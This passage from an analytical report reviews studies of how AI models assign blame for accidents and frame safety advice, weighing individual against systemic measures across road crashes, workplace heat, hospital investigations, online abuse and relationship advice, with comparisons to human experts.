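| Equal ratings | 0.167 | The same |

For private trips, both models placed much more responsibility on the driver than on a typical part of the system. For work trips, they placed only slightly more. Oguz describes the lower ratios for work trips as a sign of more systemic thinking, but they also have a simpler explanation. A private trip has no employer, so a model will normally rate company management 1, as DeepSeek did in the Stockholm case. If that driver had been making a delivery and DeepSeek had raised the company's rating from 1 to 5, the ratio would have fallen from 0.278 to 0.227 even if the driver's rating stayed the same.

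The average ratings suggest that something like this happened. Across all trips, GPT-4o rated the driver's level 4.47 on average. Even if it rated every private trip at the maximum of 5, its average for work trips would be 3.94. The same calculation for DeepSeek, whose overall average was 4.29, gives at least 3.58. On the scale in the question, 4 means "high responsibility". The models therefore still assigned responsibility to the delivery drivers, even though they usually rated the company higher.

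Oguz reports that DeepSeek's ratios were significantly lower than GPT-4o's, but the published statistics are inconsistent. With 72 answers from each model, the test result for private trips implies a roughly 8% probability that chance alone would produce such a difference, while Oguz reports less than 1%. The averages and their spread do suggest a real difference, so the mistake may be in the test result. The ratio also treats the other five levels as equally important, which Oguz acknowledges.

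### Whether the models were inconsistent

Oguz uses the term "compliance-based attribution" for models fitting their analysis to the question rather than to stable safety principles. He or she considers this more worrying than ordinary victim blaming, because a polished answer can hide an unsuitable approach, and urges regulators to require consistency. The thesis summary makes the stronger claim that models match their answers to "what they think users want to hear".

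Different answers to different questions are not necessarily inconsistent. The person at fault for one accident may not be the one best able to prevent the next, as with the unhooked machine guard. In the Stockholm case, DeepSeek similarly wrote that holding the driver accountable did not absolve others from making changes.

To show compliance, a researcher would have to keep the subject the same and vary the slant of the question. For example, the researcher could ask in one chat whether the company was mainly at fault for a crash, and in another whether the driver was. If the model answered yes both times, it would be following the user. Oguz's prompts never hinted at a preferred answer, so they can't show that the models were following the user.

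The wording did restrict the answers, though, because "Who is the most responsible" is a question about a single culprit. A model could have replied that no single party was most responsible, but that would have meant declining to answer the question. Oguz then sorted the replies into two categories, driver and company, so an answer that described responsibility as shared but put the driver first counted as "driver".

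The scenarios narrowed the choice further, because the private ones mention only the driver's error. They leave out the road surface, the car's safety features and the signs before the curve, and they attribute the few details they give to the police. Oguz wanted the descriptions to be neutral between individual and systemic causes, but when the only cause in a report is a man looking at his phone, the available facts best support naming him. An investigator could call the report incomplete, but could hardly blame a road authority without knowing anything about the road.

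The work scenarios often include another cause. In one, a driver speeds "while trying to complete a delivery on time", and in another, a driver falls asleep "after working for 16 hours straight". A company can control deadlines and shift lengths. Oguz attributes the change in blame to the purpose of the trip, but the extra details appeared along with the work purpose, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The models blamed the company most consistently for fatigue, where the long shift itself explains why the driver fell asleep. This looks more like a sensible use of limited information than the "context-driven scapegoating" that Oguz describes.

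A fairer comparison would add equally specific systemic facts to the private trips, such as that six other cars had left the road at the same curve that year and that the council had postponed a barrier. If the models still named the driver every time, the case for a bias towards individual blame would be much stronger.

Oguz also criticises the models for assigning responsibility in the same way in Stockholm and Nairobi, although the two cities have very different roads and enforcement. The criticism has some force, since Kenya's rate of road deaths is more than 13 times Sweden's. But a model can infer little about one particular curve from the city's name. The thesis's claim that the models treated the two settings "identically" is also too strong, because their prevention advice named local bodies, including Sweden's transport agency and Kenya's highway authority.

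### Three answers in one chat

In all 288 conversations, the party that a model named as most responsible also received its highest rating. Oguz takes this as evidence of stable reasoning but acknowledges that the order of the questions may have influenced the result. The models could still see their earlier choice in the chat when they gave their ratings. In three cases, two parties tied for the highest rating, and Oguz broke the tie in favour of the individual.

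Other experiments suggest that a visible answer strongly affects later ones. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let them reconsider after advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its original choice and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid it. When the choice was visible and the advice contained no information, Gemma never changed its answer. That condition is the closest to Oguz's, in which nobody challenged the earlier answer. GPT-4o also showed a marked tendency to keep its visible choices.

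The effect appears even when the first choice is random. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) used random sampling to select one of ten numbered options and kept the selection in the conversation. The model's later preference matched that selection in about 99% of continuations. Choosing a number is a much simpler task than judging a crash, but perfect agreement within a single chat is roughly what one would expect from these results. Although the ratings still show how the models spread responsibility across the other levels, they do not independently confirm who the models held most responsible.

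The answers about prevention may also have influenced the choice of culprit, though it is hard to guess in which direction. After listing measures for governments and employers, a model might have been more likely to blame a company than in a fresh chat. Or it might have been more likely to name the driver, because it had already covered everyone else. Oguz recommends changing the order of the prompts and asking each one separately, which would show whether the earlier answers had an effect and in which direction.

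### What models say without the prompt

Oguz concludes in the thesis that models can analyse a whole system when a prompt calls for it "but fail to do so spontaneously". The experiment provides no evidence for the second claim, because every conversation began by assigning the model the role of a road safety expert and asking who should act. There was no comparison group in which a model received only the crash report and a plain question such as "How can crashes like this be prevented?" Without one, nobody can tell how much of the systemic advice came from the expert role, how much came from the words "and by whom", and how much the models would have offered anyway.

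The two studies that Oguz cites in support found that detailed instructions based on a method of safety analysis improved models' results. They did not show that models leave out the system when they have no such instructions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek could have given similar answers because they learned from similar text, or because both gave the obvious answer to a short crash report, so their similarity does not establish the thesis's suggestion that the cause lies in the architecture of language models.

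Oguz's practical advice is easier to support. He advises safety professionals who want a broad analysis to ask how to prevent an accident and who should be involved, rather than who was mainly responsible. The 2,561 suggestions show that GPT-4o and DeepSeek could respond to such a request with measures for many parties. But a tired delivery driver is unlikely to phrase the question that way, and would probably ask what to do before the next shift.

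## The view that advice should fit what the asker can do

On this view, good advice starts from what the person asking can do, which for members of the public is often to change their own behaviour. A tired delivery driver who asks what to do before the next shift can't change the roster by then. Someone who accepts everything safety researchers say about the hierarchy of controls can still think the best advice for that driver is to sleep, pull over when drowsy, and tell the dispatcher.

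### Who the hierarchy is for

The hierarchy is a guide for people who control a workplace. Under *Hazard Prevention and Control*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, employers select the controls and assign each one to somebody "with the power or ability to implement" it, while workers contribute suggestions. Similarly, in European law, the *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* requires employers to take the measures needed to protect workers. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that workers' own obligations do not affect that responsibility.

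A ranking of safety measures is most useful to someone who can use all of them. A warehouse worker, a pedestrian and a person with asthma can mostly use only the ones near the bottom. For example, telling the warehouse worker that ventilation works better than a mask doesn't enable them to install it.

A worker who asks for safety advice may also need protection today. Even employers start near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls when a danger is immediate. OSHA tells them to use interim controls while they develop lasting ones, and CDC says they must provide protective equipment in the meantime. If a company with engineers and a budget can use a stopgap, it is hard to fault advice that offers one to a worker without those resources. According to OSHA's *Heat*, 50% to 70% of outdoor heat deaths occur in the first few days of work in warm conditions, before the body has built up tolerance.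 A new employee needs to know that this week, and the proposed federal heat rule won't help by then. It was still unfinished when Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* appeared in October 2026.

Adding measures for employers, manufacturers and legislators could also double the length of ChatGPT's lists, and the 2023 researchers already feared that these long, unranked lists would overwhelm people. If a colleague has started slurring words in the heat, the useful advice is to cool that person immediately and call an ambulance, and putting anything above that does harm.

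Some evaluations of models reward advice that fits what the user can do. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives its highest score to safeguards that match a user's income, health and dependants, and a low score to advice that ignores limited literacy or money. *HelpBench* (2026) also criticises costly recommendations made before the user has tried something simpler.

But the point about length is only an argument against long answers. One sentence about the employer's duties is shorter than three tips about clothing, and may be more useful than any of them.

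### Acting alone and acting through others

Critics can also reply that individuals have more power than this view assumes. A worker can report a hazard or ask for a safeguard against it. Someone buying a car can choose one with automatic braking, which works even when the driver is distracted. In the 2023 fatigue case, the operator could contact a supervisor.

Refusing dangerous work is another option, but advice about it has to be precise. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* lists four conditions, all of which must hold for US law to protect a refusal:

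- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to remove the danger, and the employer has not done so.
- The worker genuinely believes that the danger is imminent.
- The risk of death or serious injury is real enough that a reasonable person would see it too.
- There is too little time to correct the hazard through an inspection or other regular channels.

OSHA advises the worker to ask for other work and to stay on site until the employer orders them to leave. A worker who suffers retaliation has 30 days to complain. The National Law Review points out that the law gives no general right to walk off the job over potentially unsafe conditions. Someone in a hot warehouse who got only the advice "you can refuse to work" from a model could lose their job by following it.

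Acting with others may reduce the risk. *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*, from the US union CWA, recommends explaining the hazard to both the supervisor and the union steward, offering to do other safe work, and requesting an inspection if management does nothing. Workers without a union can still raise a problem together.

Workers also differ in their ability to ask for protection. Goldman, Pebley and colleagues argue in *Racial and ethnic differentials in COVID-19-related job exposures by occupational standing* (2021) that workers in higher-standing occupations are more likely to have the bargaining power to obtain it. They based this on earlier research and did not measure bargaining power themselves. If they are right, an accountant can follow the advice "talk to your employer" more easily than a meat packer can.

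### When employers supply the means

Even purely personal precautions can depend on an employer. In *Required and Voluntary Occupational Use of Hazard Controls for COVID-19 Prevention*, Billock, Groenewold and colleagues (2021) studied this with a US survey from June 2020 that asked about controls including masks, other protective equipment and physical barriers. They analyzed 742 of the 4,053 respondents, after excluding people who were not working or worked mainly from home, health care workers, those who had used protective equipment at work before the pandemic, and a few who skipped the relevant questions. For 540 of the 742, use was voluntary, meaning that the employer neither required nor prohibited it.

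Among these 540 workers, 44.9% of those whose employers supplied controls used them, compared with 22.4% of the rest. The gap was still 22.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.8 to 32.7) after the researchers adjusted for occupation and for how close people worked to others. It was 31.0 points for workers with lower household incomes and 16.3 points for those with higher incomes, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the gap differed by income.

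This is good evidence that provision and use are correlated, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. An employer who hands out masks may also encourage workers to wear them, or the danger may be more obvious in that workplace. Part of the gap is almost inevitable, because a worker who has received a mask is unlikely to lack one. Billock and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not separate types of control, recorded provision only as yes or no, and used an English-language online panel that may not represent the wider workforce. Some answers were missing, many groups were small, and the researchers lacked details of the sample design, so they may have understated the uncertainty.

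The survey also gives some support to those who favour individual advice. Of all the workers who used no controls, 77.2% thought they didn't need them, 14.8% couldn't get any and 8.1% said their employer prohibited them. More than half of the workers who had free access to controls and a free choice still did not use them. Supplying equipment was therefore not enough. Better information might have persuaded some of these workers, but the survey did not test this.

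Whether farmworkers can follow advice to drink water also depends on their working conditions. For *Experiences of heat stress and adapting practices among farmworkers in northwest Nicaragua*, Pineda Reyes, Jaime and colleagues (2026) held 11 focus groups with 91 people from farming communities. Participants knew they should drink, but described fields with no water, or with water they believed farm chemicals had polluted. Some delayed drinking to meet production quotas; one man would not drink until he had finished 100 rows. The researchers recruited people through a kidney disease study and community leaders, so the findings can't establish how common these problems are, but they do explain why workers might not follow advice they agree with.

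Supplying water doesn't always solve the problem either. The review *International migrant workers, heat exposure, and climate change* includes a study in which workers became more dehydrated over shifts and working weeks although they had water, something to drink from and time to drink. In another study, vulnerable workers would not ask for breaks. Researchers often attribute this reluctance to pay systems that reward continuous work. By contrast, *Examining Management and Employees' Perceptions of Occupational Heat Exposure* identified free supplies and workers' freedom to decide when to rest as things that made safe behaviour easier at a US construction site. Someone on piece rates may need a change in pay or targets before they can realistically follow advice to take regular breaks.

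### Advice for crossing a dangerous street

Street-design advocates make the more basic objection that better advice cannot make a dangerous street safe. Marohn (2026), in *We Built a Dangerous System. Then We Made a PSA About It*, criticises a pedestrian safety video from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The video gives tips such as looking both ways, making eye contact and not assuming that drivers will stop. It shows a person crossing safely after following the tips and, in an alternative version, being thrown out of the frame by a car after ignoring them.

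Marohn, a civil engineer who founded the advocacy group Strong Towns, argues that engineers build wide roads that encourage speed and then ask the people most exposed to adapt. When a pedestrian follows every tip and still dies, he says, officials treat the death as a failure of individual behaviour.

The county's video gives advice, which is not blame by itself. A Los Angeles police video comes closer to blame. Streetsblog USA's *LAPD Traffic Safety PSA Scolds Pedestrian for Getting Hit* (2023) objects that the police criticise a woman for being on her phone when a driver ran a red light and hit her, even though she had waited for the walk signal.

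People still have to cross the street tonight, which is the obvious objection to Marohn. Marohn partly accepts it, writing that "basic attentiveness matters". The county's timetable strengthens the objection, because the April 2026 safety plan from Allegheny County (2026) and its partners aims to eliminate traffic deaths by 2050 and has no dedicated funding. The plan prioritizes infrastructure, so the video was not the county's only response, but the plan also asks people to use roads "safely and responsibly".

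Marohn's criticism applies less directly to a language model than to a county because a model can't rebuild crossings. A county has some power over its roads, so it can offer tips instead of doing work it ought to do. A model's tips could still do similar damage if they led pedestrians to stop demanding safer streets, but Marohn offers no evidence of such an effect.

Facts about the system can also help people who can't change it. According to the plan, 9% of the county's road miles account for 79% of crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. A pedestrian who knows which roads these are can choose another route, and a resident can ask for a safer crossing where it would matter most.

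### Sorting the warehouse answer

The advice for the hot warehouse divides fairly easily by what the worker can do.

| The worker's power | Measures | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Can do now | Drink often, rest somewhere cool during breaks, watch for confusion or slurred speech in colleagues | Water within reach, and time to use it |
| Can ask for | Extra breaks, a slower pace, an earlier shift, fans or air conditioning | A supervisor for breaks and pace, usually someone more senior for cooling |
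| Cannot affect before the next shift | The weather, the metal roof, federal heat rules | Nobody for the weather, the owner for the roof, government for the rules |

The middle row depends partly on where the worker lives. Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, enforces an indoor heat standard that applies to most workplaces once they reach 82°F (28°C). Employers must provide cool drinking water and a cool-down area, and let workers take a cool-down rest when they ask for one. They must also adopt feasible engineering controls before other measures. A Californian can therefore cite a specific rule when asking for a break. In a state without its own heat law, a worker may have to rely on the much vaguer federal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards.

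A good short answer could begin with water, rest and the signs of heat stroke, then explain that drinking doesn't cool the building and that the employer is responsible for controlling the heat. It could finish with one specific request the worker could make, such as a longer break in a cool room. The roof is worth mentioning only if that helps the worker see why the upper platform is so hot, or gives a group of workers something to raise with the company.

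### When a manager, parent or official asks

If the warehouse manager asks the same question, the answer should reverse the order. The manager can move stock away from the roof, install cooling or lower the picking targets, so an answer limited to drinking tips would leave out the most effective options. OSHA's *Heat Illness Prevention* tells employers to create a prevention plan and train both workers and supervisors. Those steps are necessary but mostly administrative, and a good answer would put physical changes first. A shift supervisor with no budget would need different advice, such as how to change breaks and rotas today and how to make the case for air conditioning to the owner.

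A parent has more power in some places than in others. At home, a parent with a swimming pool is placed much like an employer and can fence the pool. On the way to school, the same parent is a pedestrian who can hold a child's hand, choose a quieter route and ask the council for a crossing. Knowing that the asker is a parent is therefore not enough to decide what kind of advice to give.

A city official should hear about street design, speed limits and the small share of roads where most serious crashes happen. On heat, the official can also use public authority. New York City did this with an executive order on worker protection, which advocates welcomed in Occupational Health & Safety's *National COSH Applauds NYC Heat Protection Order* (2026). One person can need both kinds of answer. CBS News' *PennDOT, AAA, and Pittsburgh City Council promote road safety as school opens* quotes Barb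 Warwick, a Pittsburgh councillor and mother of four, who said she was scared every day that a car would hit her children. She can teach them to cross carefully and also use her council seat to press for a safer road.

A model often has no information about the asker's role. It could ask, but that would delay help that may be urgent. It could instead state an assumption, for example by giving advice for a worker and adding a sentence on what to do "if you manage the site". This view would not justify giving a manager the same sleep tips as a machine operator, because the manager has more power to change working conditions. Neither of the main studies tested whether models adjust their advice to the asker's role.

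### Accuracy or scope

The main disagreement is over whether leaving out a systemic measure makes an answer inaccurate or is a sensible choice of scope. Critics can argue that a list of ways to stay safe implies that these measures matter most. Defenders can reply that the question "How can I stay safe?" limits the answer to what the asker can do, just as a recipe need not discuss farm policy.

Neither position works for every omission. An omission is a serious fault if it gives the reader a false belief about the danger or hides a useful step the reader could take. Otherwise it is usually a matter of scope. The fatigue answers that did not mention a supervisor were deficient, because the operator could have reported the problem. So was the answer about a distressed colleague, since the user could have looked for support at work. The burnout answer was at fault if, as the expert feared, readers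 concluded that the effects of pressure depend only on them. The air pollution answer is easier to defend, because political pressure cannot improve the air in time for this afternoon's run, and the person with asthma probably knows that they did not cause the traffic.

The view that advice should fit what the asker can do therefore justifies fewer of the 2023 omissions than it first seems to. The seriousness of the burnout omission depends partly on what readers infer from the answer, and researchers could test this. They could show one group the original answer and another the same answer with a sentence about workload and staffing, then ask both what causes burnout and what they would do next. If the extra sentence changed neither their beliefs nor their plans, the case for requiring it would be weak.

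## Other tests of models, and how human investigators compare

The two main studies tested only models, so they cannot show whether models rely on individual care more than people do. Other researchers have compared models with experts or with ordinary advice-givers, and hospital records show what human investigators recommend after an accident. Most of this evidence is indirect. Only one test, on product safety, sorted the measures a model proposed by whether they remove a hazard, guard against it or warn people about it. None of the tests counted how many measures required action from the person at risk and how many required it from somebody else.

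### ChatGPT on hammers and window blinds

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2024), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, on 4 November 2023) about six types of product with a history of recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry erase boards and bath toys. For each product, they first asked how it could fail or injure someone, then asked for a table rating the severity, likelihood and detectability of each failure. Next they asked what measures ChatGPT would recommend to reduce those risks. They used three more prompts to ask for guidance for designers, users and regulators.

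The researchers sorted the 114 recommended measures using a three-level hierarchy from product design, which ranks eliminating the hazard first, guarding against it second and warning the user last. They counted protective equipment as guarding and training as warning. Two coders worked separately and agreed well, and a third settled disagreements. They classed 63 measures (55%) as elimination, 17 (15%) as guarding and 34 (30%) as warning.

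The same model, GPT-3.5, gave a tired machine operator advice about sleep and breaks in January 2023 without suggesting that the operator talk to the supervisor. OpenAI may have updated the model in the months between the two tests, but the more obvious difference is the question. Designers use tables of product failures, so a request to reduce the risks in one suits somebody who can change the product. The result therefore supports the view that models' advice depends on the question they are asked.

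The count covers the types of measures ChatGPT proposed, not their quality. Thirteen product safety professionals reviewed the answers, producing 24 assessments of five products (nobody assessed the bath toys). One reviewer complained about a proposal to build eye protection into a hammer. The researchers cite advice to keep fire extinguishers wherever people use dry erase markers as outrageous.

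One expert objected that "too much responsibility is placed on the user rather than the manufacturer", saying, for example, that the manufacturer should remove sharp edges. Another thought ChatGPT had mistaken a household product for a workplace one and gone straight to compulsory protective equipment. So a set of answers can consist mostly of design changes and still make the wrong party responsible for a particular hazard.

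The experts also rated ChatGPT's guidance for users good or better in 67% of assessments, compared with 54% for its guidance for designers and 42% for regulators. This fits the critics' suspicion that models are better at telling individuals what to do. But the sample is small, and the experts may expect more detail in advice to designers than in advice to users.

Collier and colleagues also ran the same prompts on ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity and found similar strengths and weaknesses, but their count by level covers only GPT-3.5. They did not ask the professionals to write their own measures, so the 55% cannot be compared with a human figure.

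### What hospital investigators recommend

Hospital investigations offer a human comparison, though for a different kind of hazard. After a serious error, a hospital team often does a root cause analysis, reconstructing the event, looking for underlying causes and proposing corrective actions. Many teams then rate those actions as weak, intermediate or strong. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the rating depends on how likely an action is to work and prevent similar events.

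Suppose a nurse connects a feeding tube to an intravenous line. A reminder, a training session or a new written policy would be a weak action, because staff would have to remember it during a busy shift. A checklist or an extra nurse would be an intermediate action. A strong action would be to buy feeding tubes with connectors that do not fit intravenous lines.

Like the hierarchy of controls, the scheme grades measures by how much they depend on people's behaviour, not by who has to act. Even a weak action, such as a training session that the hospital runs, is therefore a systemic measure.

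Investigators who use the scheme also have explicit instructions to look beyond the individual. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* tells teams to focus on system-level causes and "not assign blame to individuals". It reserves the process for events that the hospital does not consider blameworthy. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, asks in *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016) for at least one intermediate or stronger action for each root cause. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet*, written for hospital risk managers, puts system fixes ahead of education alone.

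Even so, most of the corrective actions recorded at one US academic medical centre were weak. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) examined 67 events that the centre reviewed in 2020 and 2021, and followed the 148 resulting actions through 2023.

| Strength of action | Number | Share of all actions | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 84 | 56.8% | 97.6% |
| Intermediate | 36 | 24.3% | 80.6% |
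| Strong | 15 | 10.1% | 73.3% |
| Too little information to rate | 13 | 8.8% | – |

These rates imply that staff completed 82 weak actions, 29 intermediate ones and 11 strong ones. Strong actions were rare among the proposals and slightly rarer among the changes the hospital made. This is probably because a manager can send a memo in an afternoon, while new equipment needs a budget, a supplier and somebody to install it.

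The records come from one hospital, and 15 strong actions are too few for a precise completion rate. Because 57 of the 67 events had more than one corrective action, and a weak action could accompany a strong one, the figures don't show that 57% of events led only to weak actions. A completed action also did not necessarily prevent harm. Patient Safety Solutions warns that front-line staff are often completely unaware of a change that managers believe they have made.

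The Danish construction coordinators had a similar record, with administrative measures the most common and eliminations very rare.

### Models doing the investigators' work

Researchers have also asked models to analyse hospital incidents, but without grading the strength of the models' proposed actions. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o3 and Grok 3 descriptions of 19 published radiation treatment incidents, without the experts' analysis. They asked each model for a timeline, the causes (including three rounds of asking "why"), the lessons and a list of suggested actions.

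Five medical physicists, two per case, assessed the answers without knowing which model had written them. Average scores for the proposed solutions ranged from 4.08 out of 5 for o3 to 4.79 for Gemini. The physicists scored suggestions on whether they were reasonable, actionable and relevant, so a recommendation to retrain staff could earn full marks, perhaps more easily than one to redesign equipment, since retraining is easier to arrange.

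Another of the study's measures has the same problem. The researchers used software to compare each model's lessons and actions with those of the national expert panel that had written the original reports. Average similarity ranged from 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 means a near-identical meaning. This is a sensible check on relevance, but a model that matched the panel would score well even if the panel had relied heavily on training. Wang and colleagues do not report how strong the panel's own recommendations were.

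In a trial on one case, the researchers replaced the detailed prompt with a single sentence asking for a standardised root cause analysis. The model still identified broad failures in the system, so the words "root cause analysis" may be enough to elicit them. The detailed prompt also produced more specific points, including a gap in staff training.

The models were also given a report that contained no real incident. One of the four models gave no root cause analysis, and the experts agreed that the report described a routine alert with no harm and no failure in the work. The other three gave causes that the report did not support. This is only one case, but it shows that asking a model for causes can lead it to name some even when there are none. Oguz's question about who was "the most responsible" for a crash may have had a similar effect.

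*Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?* (Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 16 professionals from Finnish construction companies. The researchers gave them all a description of the renovation of a 1930s health centre in Helsinki that would stay partly open during the work. They asked them to act as the main contractor, identify the risks, analyse the most critical ones and explain how to control them. Reviewers scored the answers out of 10 without knowing that one came from a model.

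GPT-4 averaged 8.6 and the professionals 5.7. On controlling risks, the part most relevant to this report, GPT-4 averaged 8.6 and the professionals 5.8. No professional's average exceeded GPT-4's. But the researchers did not grade the measures by strength, and the risks included delays, costs and poor workmanship as well as injuries. Reviewers also seem to have given higher scores to answers that covered more. They often praised GPT-4 for being comprehensive and criticised it for being general or hard to put into practice, while some of the professionals had written very little.

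The reviewers' comments are more informative about omissions. One reviewer faulted a professional for failing to identify safety at work, and GPT-4 for missing the safety of people outside the site. Another said a professional should have considered safety and the neighbours on such a densely populated site. Experienced people evidently leave safety out too, even when they are playing the party that controls the site.

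### Advice about abuse and online safety

The professional tests put models in the position of someone with power over the hazard. Survivors of technology-enabled abuse are in nearly the opposite position, because another person is deliberately causing the danger and may control their phone, accounts and money. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee.

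The researchers took questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier interviews with survivors, and assessed 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety. They found at least one fault in 86% of them. In early trials with simple prompts, the general-purpose models' answers often gave too little weight to survivors' safety, so the researchers wrote prompts that told the models to prioritise it. These results therefore do not reflect the models' default answers, which may well be worse.

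The study did not classify advice as individual or systemic, but some of the errors closely resemble those that safety researchers criticize. In 16 cases, a model responded to online harassment by recommending new passwords. One of the questions came from a person whose former partner had posted a sexual video of them without permission. A new password does nothing about a video that is already online, and Prakash and colleagues note that such advice burdens survivors without protecting them.

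A better answer would have mentioned StopNCII.org, which makes a digital fingerprint of an intimate image so that participating platforms can find and remove copies. Models left it out 13 times where it was relevant. As with a worker's request for air conditioning, the survivor has to start the process, but the platforms then act on the harmful material itself.

Most of the other advice the models left out, however, would also have given the survivor something to do, such as using a second phone, securing accounts from a library computer or keeping a compromised device as evidence. The models also often referred survivors to support organisations and lawyers. The researchers mainly objected that the tasks the models suggested were ineffective or dangerous. In 80 instances, a model failed to warn that changes to a device or account could provoke the abuser, a risk that survivors raised 72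 times in their comments on the answers.

The survivors, 114 people with experience of such abuse, were otherwise more positive than the experts. Each rated five answers, and most felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow them. But 71 comments described answers as overwhelming, and 43 mentioned money. One participant thought getting a separate phone plan would be difficult because their spouse paid the bills.

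Survivors also rated the answers that experts considered faultless no higher than the others. There were only 22 such answers, so the comparison is weak, and survivors were judging whether they could follow the advice rather than whether it was correct. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the 2023 study, in which experts alone decided what a good answer should contain.

*HelpBench* covers a wider range of digital problems, from lost accounts to stalking. It adapted 450 questions from Reddit posts and put each one to 18 models five times, including GPT 5.0 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models scored 82% on average, but 14% of answers scored below 65%. In most model families, newer and older versions differed by three percentage points or less.

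Answers are scored on whether they are correct, clear and relevant. There is no general criterion for identifying who is responsible for a problem or who could remove it, so an answer consisting only of tasks for the user could score 100%. The evidence about individual and systemic advice comes from the examples of poor answers. One model told a user with suspected malware that the safest course was to get rid of the device. Another told a person who wanted more privacy in payment apps to open an account at a different bank. Both answers gave the user a burdensome task when a simpler one might have worked.

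*HelpBench* also criticises advice to put pressure on companies. Some models told users who had lost an account to email a named vice-president, and others suggested shaming a platform on social media, tactics the benchmark calls unsustainable on a large scale. Seven of its eight authors work at Google, which has an interest in discouraging them, but the objection is reasonable. A working appeals process helps everybody who loses an account, while an email to an executive helps one person at most, and is less likely to work once thousands of people send one. Advice that targets a powerful company can therefore still leave each user to solve the problem alone.

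### Relationship advice from models and from people

The largest comparison of models with people is *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), which covers 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. Van Nuenen gave four low-cost models the text of each post with no instructions, so the study tests their defaults. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Mistral's Ministral 8B and DeepSeek v3.2. Van Nuenen then compared each answer with the highest-voted substantial comment from a human reader.

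The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as people did, but were much less likely to recommend leaving. Van Nuenen measured this with a leave ratio, which is higher when a text has more language about leaving a relationship than about staying. The table gives the ratio for three sets of posts, with a simple average of the four models.

| Posts | Number | People | Models | Models' ratio as a share of people's |
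|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts in the comparison | 11,565 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 51% |
| All four models classified the problem as harmful | 891 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 61% |
| At least 70% of human comments favoured leaving | 153 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 53% |

Van Nuenen argues that the gap is widest where people agree most. The difference between the ratios does grow, from 0.28 to 0.41, but the models stay at roughly half the human level throughout. The human score in the last group is also bound to be high, because van Nuenen chose those posts for their human comments about leaving. The 891 posts are a better test because they were selected using the models' own classifications. The models identified harm in these posts but still advised leaving less often than the human commenters did.

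Leaving a partner and talking to one are both things the asker does, so neither is systemic advice. They still differ in how much they depend on people behaving well. Leaving, if it succeeds, ends the exposure to a controlling partner, while a conversation works only if the partner changes. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries, which left her to manage the problem from inside the relationship.

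The models did not necessarily give worse advice in general. Some people cannot afford to leave, and an abuser may become more violent when a partner tries to go. Van Nuenen does not treat the forum as a standard of good advice, and notes that its voting system favours blunt, confident answers. Advice from friends or relatives would probably be less extreme than the forum's. In a trial on 500 posts, asking the models to answer as a member of the forum closed 38% of the gap in recommendations to leave, so they could evidently give more direct advice than they did by default.

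Forum commenters were sometimes harsher than the models in assigning blame. A man wrote that he resented having to pay most of the cost of a house because his girlfriend earned less. The top comment told him he sounded selfish and that she deserved better, while a model called his anxiety understandable. He was not a victim, so this is not individual blame in the strict sense, but it illustrates how readily people make personal judgements.

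### Bicycles, cars and Google's AI Mode

In a much-repeated road safety anecdote from Streetsblog New York City's *The Perfect Beast* (2025), a writer typed single words into AI Mode, a version of Google's search engine that answers with generated text. "Bicycle" produced a definition, some health benefits and eight safety tips, such as wearing a helmet, being visible and riding predictably. "Car" produced a section on environmental damage. The writer concluded that the system makes the most vulnerable road users responsible for safety.

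The bicycle tips do fit that description. Cyclists can follow seven of the eight on their own, while the other, to use bike lanes where they exist, depends on a city having built some. None of the tips are for drivers. AI Mode took them from the US road safety agency NHTSA, whose website also advises drivers to stay alert and avoid distraction.

The contrast with cars is less convincing, because it compares crashes with pollution. It also partly contradicts the writer's argument. AI Mode mentioned policies and emission standards, while the writer preferred a list from Washington State's environment department that began with "drive less". Every item on that list is a personal behaviour change, so AI Mode's answer was more systemic. Comparing searches for "car safety" and "bicycle safety" would have been a fairer test.

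Two years earlier, the same outlet had reported a very different response from a chatbot. In Streetsblog New York City's *Paging Kevin Roose* (2023), Microsoft's Bing chatbot recommended better public transport, cycling, walking and affordable housing, and ended with a call to "shape our cities without cars". The writers admitted that it argued their case better than they did. They had been discussing cars and cities with it, whereas the AI Mode search was a single word with no context. Two anecdotes about different products can't establish a default, but they do show that the AI Mode example proves little on its own.

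### Worse than people, or the same habit

The hospital records suggest that models are not alone in preferring weak measures. The investigators had authority over the workplace, guidance that favoured system fixes and time to deliberate, yet 57% of their actions were weak. A chatbot answering a stranger in a few seconds has none of these advantages, so a similar share of weak measures from a model would not be surprising.

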